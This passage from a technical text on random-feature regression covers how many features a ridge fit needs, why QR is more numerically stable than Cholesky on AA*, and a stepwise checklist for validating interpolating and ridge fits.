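Settings that predicted well can also be far outside the conditioning theorem's assumptions. In the Darcy experiment, each input has 841 grid values, each equal to log 3 or log 12 before noise is added, so two inputs without noise are at most about 40 apart. At the stated weight scale of 0.0045, their similarity is at least 0.98, but the theorem requires it to be below 0.001.

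### How many features a ridge fit needs

With a ridge, a model no longer always needs more features than samples, but it may still need them for difficult targets. Wang (2026) proves in *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* how many features are enough when the target lies outside the kernel's function space.

Two numbers, γ and r, describe the problem. The kernel's eigenvalues fall like k^(−1/γ), so a larger γ means a richer kernel. The target's smoothness is measured by r. If we divide the target's component along the k-th eigenfunction by the r-th power of the k-th eigenvalue, the squares of the results must have a finite sum over k. Targets with r ≥ 1/2 lie in the kernel's function space, and those with smaller r may lie outside it.

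For r below 1/2, a suitably chosen ridge and a number of features of order

m^(1/(2r+γ)) log m

give a risk of order m^(−2r/(2r+γ)), the best possible rate. Earlier theorems required 2r + γ to be at least 1. Wang requires only that it exceed an index between γ and 1, which equals γ for kernels with uniformly bounded eigenfunctions. The same rate holds for heavy-tailed noise with a finite third moment, if m is large enough.

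When 2r + γ is below 1, this number of features exceeds m. With m = 10,000 and γ = 0.5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, about 460 features are enough for a target with r = 0.5, and about 28,000 for one with r = 0.2. Drawing the weights from a distribution adapted to the data can reduce the 28,000 to about 170, though finding such a distribution is a separate problem. Wang does not show that fewer features would fail.

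### Computing the fit

The obvious method, solving for the coefficients with a Cholesky factorisation of AA*, can be inaccurate because the condition number of AA* is the square of κ(A), the condition number of A. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so the relative error can reach roughly κ(A)² × 10⁻¹⁶.

Forming AA* can erase the difference between two samples before the solver starts. For example, the matrix A with rows (1, 10⁻⁸, 0) and (1, 0, 10⁻⁸) has rank 2, and κ(A) is about 1.4 × 10⁸. The diagonal entries of AA* are 1 + 10⁻¹⁶, which the computer rounds to 1. The off-diagonal entries are already 1, so all four entries of the computed AA* are 1 and its rank is 1.

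QR decomposition avoids squaring the condition number by working on A itself. It factors A* as QR, where Q has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R is an m by m upper triangular matrix. Solving R*z = y and setting c = Qz gives the minimum-norm fit, with a relative error of order κ(A) × 10⁻¹⁶.

| κ(A) | Digits left, Cholesky on AA* | Digits left, QR on A |
|---|---|---|
| 10² | 12 | 14 |
| 10⁴ | 8 | 12 |
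| 10⁶ | 4 | 10 |
| 10⁸ | None | 8 |

These are rough worst cases. For N much larger than m, QR takes about twice as many arithmetic operations as forming and factorising AA*.

A ridge makes Cholesky safe again if λ is large enough. With λ = 10⁻⁶ s_max², the condition number of AA* + λI is at most about a million, which leaves about ten accurate digits. For a much smaller λ, one can apply QR to A* with √λ I stacked underneath. The first N entries of the resulting minimum-norm solution are the ridge coefficients.

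The singular value decomposition takes more computation than QR but shows which directions make the problem ill-conditioned. One can then discard every direction whose singular value lies below a cutoff. This regularises the fit, which omits the labels' components in those directions and so no longer interpolates. Unlike a ridge, which shrinks directions more the weaker they are, a cutoff removes the weak ones completely. Many library routines apply a small cutoff by default, so a user who asks for the minimum-norm interpolator may get a regularised fit without noticing unless they check the training error.

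For smooth features in low dimension, κ(A) can exceed 10¹⁶, and then even QR leaves no reliable digits in the coefficients. It is better to change the features. Ming and Yu recommend a frequency scale equal to or slightly above the one at which the target varies, because too small a scale misses detail and makes the matrix severely ill-conditioned.

### Checking a fit

The following checks go from cheap to expensive, and a failure at one step often explains what would go wrong at the next.

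1. **Look for duplicate and nearly duplicate inputs.** Identical inputs with different labels rule out an exact fit. For ReLU features without a bias, also look for inputs that are positive multiples of each other.

2. **Compute the singular values of A.** The actual values settle what a theorem could only make probable. If κ(A) is near 10⁸, avoid AA*, and if it is near 10¹⁶, treat the matrix as numerically rank-deficient. The ratios y_i/s_i show which directions produce the large coefficients.

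3. **Vary N and the random seed.** If the condition number stops improving as N grows, the limiting kernel matrix is the obstacle, and only different features or inputs will help. If predictions change a lot between seeds, N is probably too close to m. For Gaussian features, the variance between seeds should roughly halve when N − m doubles. Averaging the fits from several seeds also reduces it.

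4. **Compare errors on held-out data.** Choose λ on a validation set, including values close to zero, and then compare the interpolator, the tuned ridge fit and the zero predictor on a separate test set. Noise in the test labels adds the same expected amount to all three errors, so their differences estimate the differences in risk. If the ridge fit wins clearly, the interpolator is paying for fitting noise or for being too close to the threshold. If neither fit beats the zero predictor, try a different frequency scale or kind of feature before adding more features of the same kind.
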